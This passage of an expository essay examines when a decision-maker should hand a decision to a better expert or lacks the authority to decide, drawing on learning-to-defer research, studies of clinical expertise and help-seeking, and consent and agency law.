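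These tests used problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell that stopping early had done no harm. An agent repairing a real program has no answer key, but it can often run the program, and a failed test shows that a repair is wrong more reliably than the agent's own reasoning does. If a test run takes a second and can be undone, the agent should usually run it before thinking for another minute.

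## Handing a decision to someone who would make it better

Sometimes another test or another hour of thought would hardly help, because the person deciding isn't good enough at this kind of decision. The doctor whose patient had a kidney transplant was in this position, even with the whole file in front of her. To decide whether to hand the patient over, she had to compare how well she would choose with how well someone else would.

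The simplest version of this choice arises for machines that sort things. A program that reads handwritten amounts on cheques can give its best guess or reject the cheque and leave it for a clerk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the program should reject a case when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a misread cheque loses 10 units and the clerk's time costs 1, the program should reject any cheque that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

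A stricter limit prevents more errors but rejects more cheques. If the limit is 10%, tightening it slightly would also reject cheques with almost exactly a 10% chance of error, so ten more rejections would prevent about one error. Chow showed that one can calculate the error rate from how the share of rejected cases changes with the limit.

All this assumes that the program's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections, and proposes a separate limit for each category. If the program is overconfident about sevens, for example, the limit for sevens can be made stricter. Separate limits improved the results on satellite and aerial images, but someone has to discover the overconfidence before correcting for it.

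### Comparing oneself with a particular expert

Chow's rule puts a single price on rejection, whoever takes the case next. That suits cheques, which any clerk can read, but a specialist may be excellent with one patient and no better than the doctor with another. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the loss from handing over depend on how the expert would do on the case in question. In the version that *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) sets out, one should hand over when

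own expected loss on this case > expert's expected loss on this case + cost of handing over

Suppose the doctor has a 12% chance of choosing the wrong treatment for the transplant patient, and the specialist has a 5% chance. Handing over takes time and effort and delays treatment. Suppose these drawbacks are as bad as adding 4 percentage points to the chance of a mistake. Handing over is then as bad as a 9% chance of a mistake, which is less than 12%, so the doctor should do it. If her chance of a mistake were 8%, she should keep the patient, even though the specialist would still be more likely to choose the right treatment.

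Adding these figures makes sense only if they are in the same units. If a wrong choice loses 10 units, the doctor's expected loss is 1.2, the specialist's is 0.5, and handing over loses another 0.4. The sum also treats every mistake as equally bad. In the sore throat example, leaving an infected patient untreated lost 8 units and treating a healthy one lost 2, so a doctor who mostly made the less harmful mistake could reasonably keep a patient despite having a higher error rate than the specialist. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for part of this by multiplying the expert's error by a weight before adding a fixed amount for her time.

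A doctor should not always hand over the patient she is most likely to get wrong. If she has a 30% chance of error with a baffling patient and the specialist has a 28% chance, handing over scores 32, which is worse than her own 30, so she should carry on. A specialist who is equally baffled is of little use, though the doctor may want to do more tests.

### How an average record can mislead

The rule depends on the specialist's chance of error with this patient, but the doctor is more likely to know her general reputation, which can be very different. Suppose the specialist is wrong in 5% of cases overall. Nine tenths of her patients have ordinary problems, and she is wrong about 3% of them. The rest have a rare complication, and she is wrong about 23% of those. A doctor with a 12% chance of error who relied on the 5% average would hand over a patient with the rare complication, nearly doubling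 the risk of a mistake.

A specialist's record can also look worse than she deserves, because other doctors send her their difficult patients.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Simple cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor (95% simple, 5% difficult) | 4% | 24% | 5% |
| Specialist (20% simple, 80% difficult) | 2% | 17% | 14% |

The specialist has a lower error rate than the family doctor with both simple and difficult cases, but her overall error rate is nearly three times as high. If we again count a handover as 4 points of error, the family doctor should keep the simple cases, where the family doctor's error rate is 4 and the specialist's is 6 including the handover. The difficult cases should be referred, because the corresponding figures are 24 and 21. Anyone who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the family doctor should never refer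 anyone.

The expert may also have different information, as can happen between the program and the expert in Mozannar and Sontag's model. A specialist who examines the patient may notice something that isn't in the file, while the family doctor may know that this patient never finishes a course of tablets. If the family doctor doesn't pass that on, the specialist will do worse than her record suggests.

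### Trusting an expert's probabilities

Often the doctor doesn't know the specialist's error rate and has only a view about how far to trust her opinions. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what kind of trust is needed before it makes sense to let the expert decide.

The principle that one should adopt an expert's probabilities whenever one learns them, which philosophers call Reflection, fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose the best judge of infections in a hospital is only 70% sure that her opinion is the best one available. Someone who learns that it is the best knows something she doesn't, so he shouldn't simply copy her probabilities.

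A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she also learned what her own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues show that this requirement is too weak. Suppose a doctor thinks an infection is 50% likely. Her colleague puts it at 20% whenever the patient is infected and at 80% whenever the patient is healthy. She knows this, so she could work out the truth from his figure, and so could he if he learned what his own figure was. She can therefore count him as an expert under New Reflection, but if she let him choose the treatment, he could be wrong every time.

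Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, that the expert's probabilities settle it rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Here X can be any quantity that depends on the facts, such as how many units of benefit a drug would bring. E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, whatever it turns out to be, and E_π is the estimate of the person who may hand over the decision. If she learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should also be at least t.

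Someone who lacks total trust in a specialist should not hand over every decision to her. Suppose the specialist's estimate of a drug's benefit is always either at least 3 units or below 2, and a doctor who learned that it was at least 3 would expect a benefit of only 1. If the alternative is a treatment that is certain to gain 2 units, the specialist would choose the drug whenever her estimate was high, and the doctor would expect this to lose 1 unit each time. The harder part of the proof shows that total trust rules out every case of this kind.

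Trusting an expert on every yes-or-no question is not enough to justify handing them a decision. In a medical version of one counterexample, a patient has one of three illnesses, to which the doctor gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The doctor trusts a specialist's probability for each illness, and for any combination of them, in the sense that learning it was high would make her own high too. A drug would gain 29 units if the patient has the first illness, but lose 3 if she has the second and 13 if she has the third. The doctor doesn't know the specialist's exact probabilities, but she knows they are one of three sets, and that the drug is worth giving on any of them. On her own probabilities, the drug's expected value is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, so she would rather not give it.

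The theorem assumes a finite number of possibilities, exact probabilities for both people, and no loss from handing over the decision itself. It also assumes that the expert chooses by expected utility, using the values of the person she is deciding for. This last condition can easily fail in practice. A specialist who thought the antibiotic twice as harmful as the patient does would have a treatment threshold of 0.33 instead of 0.2. If she correctly put the probability of infection at 0.25, she would withhold the antibiotic even though the patient's own values favour taking it.

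The theorem also concerns trust about everything, whereas most people trust a doctor about infections but not about their careers. Dorst and colleagues define a limited version for particular questions. They show that anyone who would hand over all decisions on a question must have total trust about that question, but the converse is only a conjecture. For a single patient, the doctor only needs to expect the specialist to do better on this one decision, by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of handing it over.

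### Asking for an opinion instead

*Local Trust*, an essay based on the same work, gives an example in which someone can do better than handing over the decision. Alice is excellent at forecasting rain but slightly overconfident. When she says 75%, a bettor who knows her record thinks rain is 70% likely. Letting Alice decide his bets would serve him better than relying on his own initial estimate of 40%, but he would do better still by hearing her forecast and then deciding for himself. Suppose a bet gains 28 units if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, so that it is worth taking only when rain is more than 72% likely. Alice would take it after forecasting 75%, but he would rightly decline because he thinks the chance is only 70%.

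A reader of the essay objected that this makes him a better judge of Alice's accuracy than she is. The reply is that Alice is an expert on rain and needn't be an expert on how good her own forecasts are. This is plausible for someone who has seen hundreds of her forecasts, but a doctor who has referred three patients to a specialist has no such record, so any correction she makes may be worse than none.

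Asking for an opinion also lets the doctor take the patient's values into account. She can ask the specialist how likely each drug is to cause harm, then discuss with the patient how much that harm matters. But she has to be able to use the answer. If choosing the antibiotic means weighing a dozen drug interactions, the specialist may be unable to summarise their knowledge in a few numbers, and it is safer to let the specialist choose.

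### Whether people know their own limits

In the transplant example, handing the patient over was better by only 3 points. A doctor who thought her chance of error was 6% when it was really 12% would keep the patient. The rule therefore works badly for people who don't know how often they are wrong, and they may be the ones who most need help.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) consider when people can trust their own judgment. They came to the question from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, usually considering only one option. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed his predictions were almost worthless.

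They agree that skilled intuition requires a situation with reliable signs of what is going on or what will happen next, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Some nurses who care for newborns can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, though at first they can't explain how. A trader who predicts share prices has no comparable signs to learn, because the price already reflects whatever the public knows.

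Feedback can also be false. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has this kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is, so several weak signs that repeat the same information can make a person very sure. They also think most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at detecting fraud, and her success with invoices can make her too confident about fraud.

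A doctor can therefore learn more about whether to trust her judgment by asking how many similar patients she has treated, and whether she found out what happened to them, than by asking how sure she feels. Family doctors often don't find out what happened to patients with sore throats. Those who get better don't come back, and those who get worse may go to a hospital, so the doctor may never learn which of her guesses were wrong.

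In their article, Kahneman and Klein discuss existing studies rather than run a new test, and they still disagree on some points. Klein's experts, such as engineers and weather forecasters, tend to refuse questions outside their field and to know who could answer them, while Kahneman had in mind financial analysts and psychotherapists, who get little clear feedback on their long-term predictions. Both accounts can be true, since people learn their limits best in work where they quickly see their mistakes.

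A formula may also be the better judge. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no clear difference in 65. The rules had a large advantage in several tasks, including detecting throat infections, so the doctor with the sore throat patient might do well to let a formula estimate the probability of infection. She still has to watch for patients the formula was not designed for, but Kahneman and Klein warn that people become less vigilant once a machine is in charge.

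Direct evidence on doctors is discouraging. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of themselves and an outside measure. In 13 of them, the two were weakly related, unrelated or inversely related. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones rated themselves least accurately. But most of these doctors were rating their general ability in some area. A doctor who overrates that ability may still notice that something is odd about a particular patient, which is the kind of self-knowledge the rule requires.

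### How surgeons notice that a routine no longer fits

Experts do much of their work automatically, and few could stop at every step to consider handing the decision to someone else. They need to notice when to stop relying on habit. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) proposes that noticing this is a central part of expert judgment, alongside knowledge and technical skill.

Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) looked for such moments in surgery in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*. They interviewed 28 surgeons from various specialties and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons through 29 operations lasting 147 hours in all. The surgeons' responses ranged from stopping completely to what the paper calls "fine-tuning", in which they carried on while paying closer attention to some small difficulty. The paper also describes "drifting", in which a surgeon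 continued automatically when she should have slowed down, and made an error or nearly did.

A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), distinguishes the slowdowns that surgeons plan from those prompted by a surprise. A surgeon may decide before an operation to slow down when she reaches a particular blood vessel near the thyroid, or because a scan looked abnormal. Or she may discover during the operation that a tumour is stuck to the tissue around it. The surgeons said that fatigue and confidence influenced whether they slowed down. The influence of fatigue is worrying because a tired surgeon is presumably both more likely to make a mistake and less likely to see it coming.

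These studies describe what slowing down looks like, but they can't show how often surgeons fail to do it, because the surgeons interviewed could report only the occasions they had noticed. A surgeon who slows down may think for a minute and carry on alone, but she has a chance to ask for help that she doesn't have while she is drifting. Planned pauses are more dependable than unplanned ones because she chooses them before she is tired or absorbed in the work.

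### Why people who need help don't ask

A trainee may know that her supervisor would make a better decision and still not call him. For *With a grain of salt?*, Sturman, Jorm and Parker (2020) held focus groups with 16 Australian doctors training in general practice. Time was a common obstacle. Some had waited up to 20 minutes for a supervisor to finish with his own patient, while their other patients sat in the waiting room. Trainees also described going ahead with a plan while they waited, which risked embarrassment if the supervisor then changed it.

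The supervisor's response also affected whether trainees asked again. One trainee called her supervisor and asked him to examine a patient's abdomen. He asked what she thought should happen. She said the patient should go to hospital, and he agreed in a way that suggested he saw no need to examine the patient himself. Another trainee rarely called for help because she and her supervisor hardly knew each other and he took little interest in teaching. Trainees also doubted some of the advice. One thought doctors who had practised for many years were too willing to prescribe antibiotics.

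Sturman and colleagues also summarise earlier hospital research, which found that asking for help can make a trainee look uncertain, disrupt the team's work and reduce her independence. These effects mostly fall on the trainee rather than the patient. With the figures from the transplant case, handing over is better for the patient, scoring 5 + 4 = 9 against 12 for carrying on. If the trainee counts her embarrassment as another 4 points, handing over comes to 13 for her, so she carries on. That is the wrong choice for the patient, even though she has judged her own competence correctly.

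Some of this embarrassment may be needless. In *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training* (Sturman, Tapley and colleagues, 2020), 778 trainees reported how they thought asking for help affected patients' opinion of them. Only 19% thought it made them seem less competent, while 25% thought it made them seem more competent and 57% saw no difference. Trainees new to their practice were more likely to fear making a bad impression. The survey did not include patients, so it shows only what trainees believe.

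The survey also casts some doubt on how much these fears affect what trainees do. Just over half preferred to discuss a patient out of the patient's hearing. But those who disliked asking in front of patients, or thought it made them look bad, were no more likely than others to say they rarely or never did so. They may ask anyway when they have to, or the question may have been too crude to detect a difference.

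Waiting to ask can also be sensible. Trainees in the focus groups said that as they gained experience, they would rule out anything urgent and then discuss the patient at lunchtime. This makes asking less disruptive, and they still get the supervisor's advice. Trainees in their first six months ask for help in about 11% of consultations, but we can't tell from this figure whether they ask too little, because nobody knows how often a supervisor would have chosen differently in the other 89%.

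### Fixed triggers

A hospital can decide in advance when staff must call for help, so that it doesn't rely on them to judge their own limits. A nurse who calls because a patient's blood pressure is below a set figure doesn't have to decide whether she can manage alone, and calling isn't an admission that she can't.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reports the largest trial of this idea, MERIT, which took place in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve hospitals, chosen at random, introduced a team that staff could call before a patient's heart stopped, and the other eleven carried on as usual. Staff were to call if, for example, systolic blood pressure fell below 90 or pulse rose above 140, or if they were seriously worried about a patient for any other reason.

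| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | Emergency team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for emergency help | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions (combined) | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Staff called for help nearly three times as often, but the small difference in outcomes could easily have been due to chance. The difference may have been small partly because staff often didn't follow the triggers. They had called for help for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. The trial therefore tested the effect of introducing triggers rather than the effect of everyone following them. It was also too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, because bad outcomes were rarer than expected and varied a lot between hospitals.

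Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the MERIT data in *The Relationship Between Early Emergency Team Calls and Serious Adverse Events*. There were fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where a larger share of calls came early, meaning that they did not involve a cardiac arrest or death. This is consistent with early calls saving lives, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hospital with fewer cardiac arrests will have fewer late calls for that reason alone, which raises the share of early ones.

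Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, combined 29 studies and found that hospitals with rapid response teams had about 13% lower mortality among adults and 35% fewer cardiac arrests. Most of these studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across all the hospitals taken together, but the trial could not attribute the fall to the teams. The later evidence makes a benefit more likely than MERIT alone did, but the size of any benefit is still uncertain.

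A trigger also detects only the problems it measures. Low blood pressure will bring the team to a collapsing patient, but not to one whose doctor has chosen the wrong antibiotic. To catch that kind of mistake, a practice needs triggers based on the type of case, such as a rule that a transplant specialist must approve any new drug for a transplant patient. Under this rule, the doctor will sometimes refer a patient she could have treated well, but the rule may still work better than leaving the choice to her if she is a poor judge of which patients she can treat.

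### Handing over too often

Calling for help delays the patient and takes up the expert's time, so a slightly better decision may not justify the call. A doctor who considers only her own patient will overlook the delay she causes to other patients.

This delay can grow quickly. Suppose a specialist can deal with five referrals an hour and receives four. If referrals arrive at random and vary in length as in the standard queueing model, patients wait 48 minutes on average. If she receives 4.5 an hour, they wait 108 minutes, so an increase of one eighth in referrals more than doubles the wait. For a patient who is getting worse, the longer wait raises the loss from handing over above 4 points.

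When a specialist is short of time, doctors should send her the patients she can help most. A patient for whom she would cut the chance of error from 12% to 5% should come before one for whom she would cut it from 30% to 28%. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a system that divides cases between a program and several people, within limits on those people's workload. A clinic can get a similar result by raising the reduction in error it requires for a referral until the number of referrals fits the specialist's time.

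A trainee who always hands decisions over also never learns to make them. In *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018) reviewed 90 papers on how hospital doctors learn from their seniors. Supervisors who kept nearly all decisions to themselves left trainees frustrated and badly prepared to work alone. When supervisors left trainees almost entirely to themselves, patients were put at risk and the trainees felt overwhelmed. Most of the papers were based on interviews or observation, so they explain how each style does harm but don't measure how much.

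Learning can change the result in the transplant case. Suppose that treating 50 such patients herself would cut the trainee's chance of error from 12% to 6%. Keeping those patients instead of handing them over would lose 3 points each, or about 1.5 mistakes in total. After that, keeping a patient would score 6, against 9 for handing over, so the next 50 patients would make up the loss and keeping later patients would produce a net gain. But the first 50 would bear extra risk for the benefit of later patients.

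A supervisor can avoid most of this risk by asking the trainee what she would do before he gives his own view. The patient gets the supervisor's decision, and the trainee finds out immediately whether hers was different. Some of the trainees in Sturman, Jorm and Parker's focus groups valued supervisors who drew out their reasoning by asking what else the problem could be. Asking first takes longer than giving the answer, so a busy supervisor may have to save it for decisions the trainee will soon have to make alone. If he also tells her later how the patient did, she gets the feedback she needs to judge when to call him next time.

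## Lacking the authority to decide

A trainee who consults her supervisor often gets both better judgment and permission to act. But sometimes the most skilled person available has no right to decide. Suppose a surgeon is certain that a man will die unless she amputates his gangrenous foot, and she is right. The man is an adult who understands the danger, and he refuses. She may not amputate without his permission.

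Someone can have competence and authority, either one without the other, or neither.

| | Has authority | Lacks authority |
|---|---|---|
| Has competence | A surgeon plans to remove an appendix, and the patient has agreed | A surgeon knows which operation is needed, but the patient refuses it |
| Lacks competence | A family doctor may prescribe for a transplant patient but cannot judge which drug is safe | A hospital porter suspects that a patient's drip is running too fast |

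A surgeon can operate if the patient has agreed, but if the patient refuses, only the patient can give permission. A family doctor may need a specialist's help with a prescription even though the law lets her write it herself. A hospital porter who sees a problem with a patient's drip shouldn't touch it, but he should tell a nurse at once, because he may be the only one who has noticed.

### Consent to treatment

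The best-known judgment on consent is the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff went into hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Doctors found a lump and said they couldn't identify it without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but told the house physician, a night nurse and the doctor who gave her the ether that there must be no operation. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers.

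Schloendorff said she had agreed to a diagnosis but forbidden an operation. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her, but the New York Court of Appeals had to assume that her account was true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. It held that an adult of sound mind may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. The wrong was trespass rather than negligence, so even a perfectly performed operation would have been wrong. Schloendorff still lost, because the court considered the doctors, not the hospital, responsible for what they did.

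The court required a simpler form of consent than patients expect today. According to LSU Law Center's *Defining Consent*, a doctor historically needed only the patient's permission before starting treatment. Later courts added a duty to explain the risks and alternatives, which is what "informed" consent now means. Scholars have questioned whether the case deserves to be a symbol of patients' rights, and *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) uses recently discovered records to suggest another way of understanding it. These doubts concern the history of the case, and the rule itself is now well established.

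Good faith does not replace consent. In Re F (1989), the House of Lords considered the case of a woman who could not consent. Lord Goff thought that a surgeon who mistakenly believes a patient has agreed to an operation may commit a trespass by performing it, even though the operation is not hostile.

A patient can also refuse treatment for reasons that doctors find poor. In 1993 an English court considered the case of a man with paranoid schizophrenia who had a gangrenous foot and refused amputation. His surgeon thought he had only a 15% chance of surviving without it. The judge found that he understood the choice and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent. The man survived after a smaller operation, but the judge's decision would have been just as sound if he had died.

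The patient's authority has limits too. Under the GMC's guidance on consent, a doctor must respect a capable adult's refusal but need not provide a treatment she believes would not serve the patient's needs. An operation therefore requires both of them to agree.

### What instructions allow

When one person acts for another under instructions, lawyers call the first the agent and the second the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority to take an action when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that he wants her to take it. She has a duty to act only within that authority and to follow his lawful instructions.

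An agent's authority is judged at the moment she acts, so it can end before anyone withdraws it. It ends when circumstances should lead her to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose a man tells his agent to buy a house at tomorrow's auction, and the house burns down tonight. She should not bid, even though he has not changed his instructions.

No principal can list every step, so the law allows an agent to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country, who may buy petrol at the principal's expense but not a games console.

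Sometimes an act would achieve the principal's objective and still go too far. Open Casebook describes a woman whose relatives have authorised her to settle a lawsuit with a man who leases their land for timber. She could end the dispute by giving him the land, but that is a much larger step than resolving a quarrel about a lease, and a reasonable person would ask the rest of the family first.

A routine act can also have an unusual consequence. In another of the casebook's examples, a photographer lets his business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what he has told her, she believes she may not make other agreements on his behalf. A cheque arrives with a notice on the back that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Depositing cheques is her job, but endorsing this one would also give up his claims, which she knows he has not authorised.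 She should show him the cheque.

An agent doesn't gain actual authority by guessing that the principal would be pleased. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who buys her boss a $5 coffee because of a magazine article and has the seller bill him. She probably has no actual authority, because her belief that he would be pleased came from the article and not from anything he had said or done.

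An agent may also be able to do things she has no right to do. Suppose a company appoints a managing director but privately forbids him to sign large contracts. If he signs one anyway, a supplier who doesn't know about the restriction can hold the company to it, because the company made him look entitled to sign. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* calls this apparent authority. The director remains liable to the company for its loss. An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

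The company can approve the contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, and this normally ends its claim against the director. But a director who signs in the hope of later approval puts the company's interests at risk. Singapore Law Watch notes that a principal may feel compelled to ratify, for instance to protect its reputation, and that the agent may then still be liable. Approval under such pressure is weak evidence that the principal would have agreed beforehand.

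### Limits that a client cannot remove

A client's permission covers only what the client is entitled to decide. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires engineers to act as faithful agents of their clients, but to put public safety first and approve only documents that meet the applicable standards. A developer who wants to save money therefore can't authorise an engineer to approve a beam that is too weak, because it could injure other people if it failed.

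A patient may be happy for her family doctor to manage her transplant drugs, but she can't release the doctor from the General Medical Council's rule against working beyond one's competence.

### Offices that only diagnose

Some institutions employ people to find problems but deliberately deny them the power to fix them. An auditor, for example, checks a company's accounts and often its controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every payment. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a public company's auditor from designing its financial information systems or running its internal audit. Congress passed the act after the collapse of Enron, which in 2000 had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

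An auditor who had designed the controls would be checking her own work and would have a reason to overlook its flaws. If auditors could order changes, managers could also blame them when the new controls failed, and the company would have no independent person to judge what had gone wrong.

Similarly, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes to regulators and companies, but cannot order anyone to make them. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and a 1974 law made it independent because an investigation may find that the department's own rules were too weak. US law also keeps the board's reports on the causes of accidents out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and crews less reason to withhold information.

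The separation also protects the people who would pay for a change. An investigator asks what would have prevented the crash, while a regulator has to ask whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Regulators normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before imposing it. If an investigator could impose a rule directly, the people affected would lose that chance to comment.

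The drawback is that a correct finding may not be acted on for a long time, if ever. In 1969 two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The board recommended a system that would stop a train automatically if its driver missed a signal. Congress did not require such a system until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways did not finish installing it until 2020. By the board's count, more than 300 people had died in accidents that the system could have prevented.

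Yet this was not simply neglect, because the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that installing and running the system would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth. People can dispute how the agency valued those benefits, but the disagreement was largely about how much to spend on preventing a death, and crash investigators have no special expertise in that question.

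The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and can't give them orders either, finds that agencies carry out about three quarters of its recommendations within four years. It measures at four years because agencies rarely act on recommendations that have been open longer.

These percentages give equal weight to a recommendation to reword a manual and one to refit thousands of locomotives. An office can also raise its percentage by recommending only what agencies already intend to do. A better measure would weight each recommendation by the harm it would prevent and count the years of delay.

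Some laws make investigators' recommendations harder to ignore but don't give investigators the power to decide. The US Secretary of Transportation, for example, must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, which other people can then judge.

### The unconscious patient

The duty to get consent would be disastrous if it had no exceptions, since an unconscious patient can't agree to anything. The New York Court of Appeals made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon must operate before she can get consent. In Re F, Lord Goff based the exception on necessity, and set two conditions:

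1. It is necessary to act, and it is not practicable to communicate with the person.
2. The action is one that a reasonable person would take in all the circumstances, in the best interests of the person who needs help.

He added that nobody may intervene when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or against the patient's known wishes, to the extent that the patient was able to form them rationally. A surgeon can therefore give blood to an unconscious stranger unless the stranger is carrying a valid refusal of blood.

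The exception covers only what can't wait. Lord Goff gave the example of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from the wreckage of a railway accident. Until such a patient wakes, the surgeon should do no more than his best interests reasonably require. If she notices that his other knee needs an operation, she should ask him about it when he recovers.

It is harder to know what to do when a surgeon finds a second problem during an operation the patient has agreed to. The House of Lords left this question open but mentioned two Canadian cases. In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found a diseased testicle and removed it. The court accepted that leaving it would have endangered the patient and that waiting was unreasonable. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found tumours in the patient's womb that could have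 made another pregnancy dangerous, so he tied her fallopian tubes. Although it was convenient to do both procedures at once, he was liable because the danger was not immediate and she could have decided for herself later.

Schloendorff was also unconscious when the surgeons removed her tumour, but if her account was true, the exception did not apply. She had already refused the operation, and she was unconscious only because they had given her ether. They could have let her wake up and told her what they had found.

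Lord Goff pointed out that there is no reason to wait when a patient will never be able to consent, so the principle can cover ordinary care such as dental treatment or help with dressing. It rests on necessity, and an emergency is only one common cause of necessity. The case concerned whether doctors could sterilise a 36-year-old woman who lacked the mental capacity to decide. The House of Lords allowed the operation but thought that in such cases doctors should first ask a court to declare it lawful. Sterilisation is irreversible, and in an earlier case a well-qualified doctor and a caring mother had supported sterilising a girl who turned out not to need it.

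A wide exception also gives a lot of power to whoever uses it. In *Regina v Bournewood Community and Mental Health NHS Trust, Ex Parte L* (1998), the judges accepted that necessity could justify a hospital keeping a patient who lacked capacity. Lord Steyn warned that the principle had none of the safeguards of mental health legislation and left psychiatrists with "effective and unqualified control". Parliament has since set out rules for such patients in the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

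### The owner who cannot be reached

Property raises a similar problem. *Section 189 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* gives an agent authority in an emergency to protect the principal from loss as a person of ordinary prudence would protect himself. In its example, a merchant sends provisions to an agent in Calcutta with instructions to forward them to Cuttack. The agent may sell them in Calcutta if they would spoil on the journey.

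He should try to contact the merchant first. Under *Section 214 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, an agent in difficulty must use all reasonable diligence to reach his principal and get instructions. Thomson Reuters lists similar conditions for other countries whose law follows English precedents. The agent must already have been entrusted with the property, action must be commercially necessary, contacting the owner must be impossible or extremely difficult, and the agent must act in good faith for the owner's benefit.

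In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), a railway delivered a horse to a station, but nobody came to collect it. The stationmaster sent it to a nearby stable, the railway paid the bill, and the court made the owner repay the railway. The railway had done only what was needed to keep the horse safe until its owner could take over.

In other cases, courts found that agents had exceeded their authority. A railway sold a load of tomatoes during a strike because they were starting to rot. In 1921 an English court ordered it to pay the owner damages because it could have contacted him first and had not. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp & Heacock* (1924), London fur dealers could not deliver skins to a buyer in Romania because of the war, so they sold them to others. They could not reach the buyer, but they had no need to sell because furs keep well in cold storage. The judge also found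 that they had not acted in good faith.

The agent in Calcutta should therefore look for a smaller step before he sells. Suppose the provisions would fetch 60 units in Calcutta but 100 in Cuttack. Ice would keep them fresh for two more days for 5 units, and the merchant can reply to a message by tomorrow. The agent should buy the ice and send the message. The merchant may know of a faster boat, and if he doesn't, he can still order the sale. If there is no ice and the provisions will be worthless by morning, the agent can sell without waiting. But the emergency would not justify investing the proceeds in something he thinks the merchant would like.

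Modern communications have narrowed this exception. Lord Goff traced it partly to ships' captains in distant ports, who might have been unable to reach the owner for months. An agent with a telephone can rarely claim that asking was impossible, though he may still have to act if the principal doesn't answer in time.

### The engineer whose warning is overruled

An engineer whose client rejects a safety warning can't claim that he was unable to ask, because the client has already answered. However, the people in danger have not agreed to the risk and may not know about it.

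If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires him to notify his employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". This changes whom he may tell but gives him no power over the property. He can report a dangerous block of flats to the city's inspectors, who can order people out, but he can't lock people out himself.

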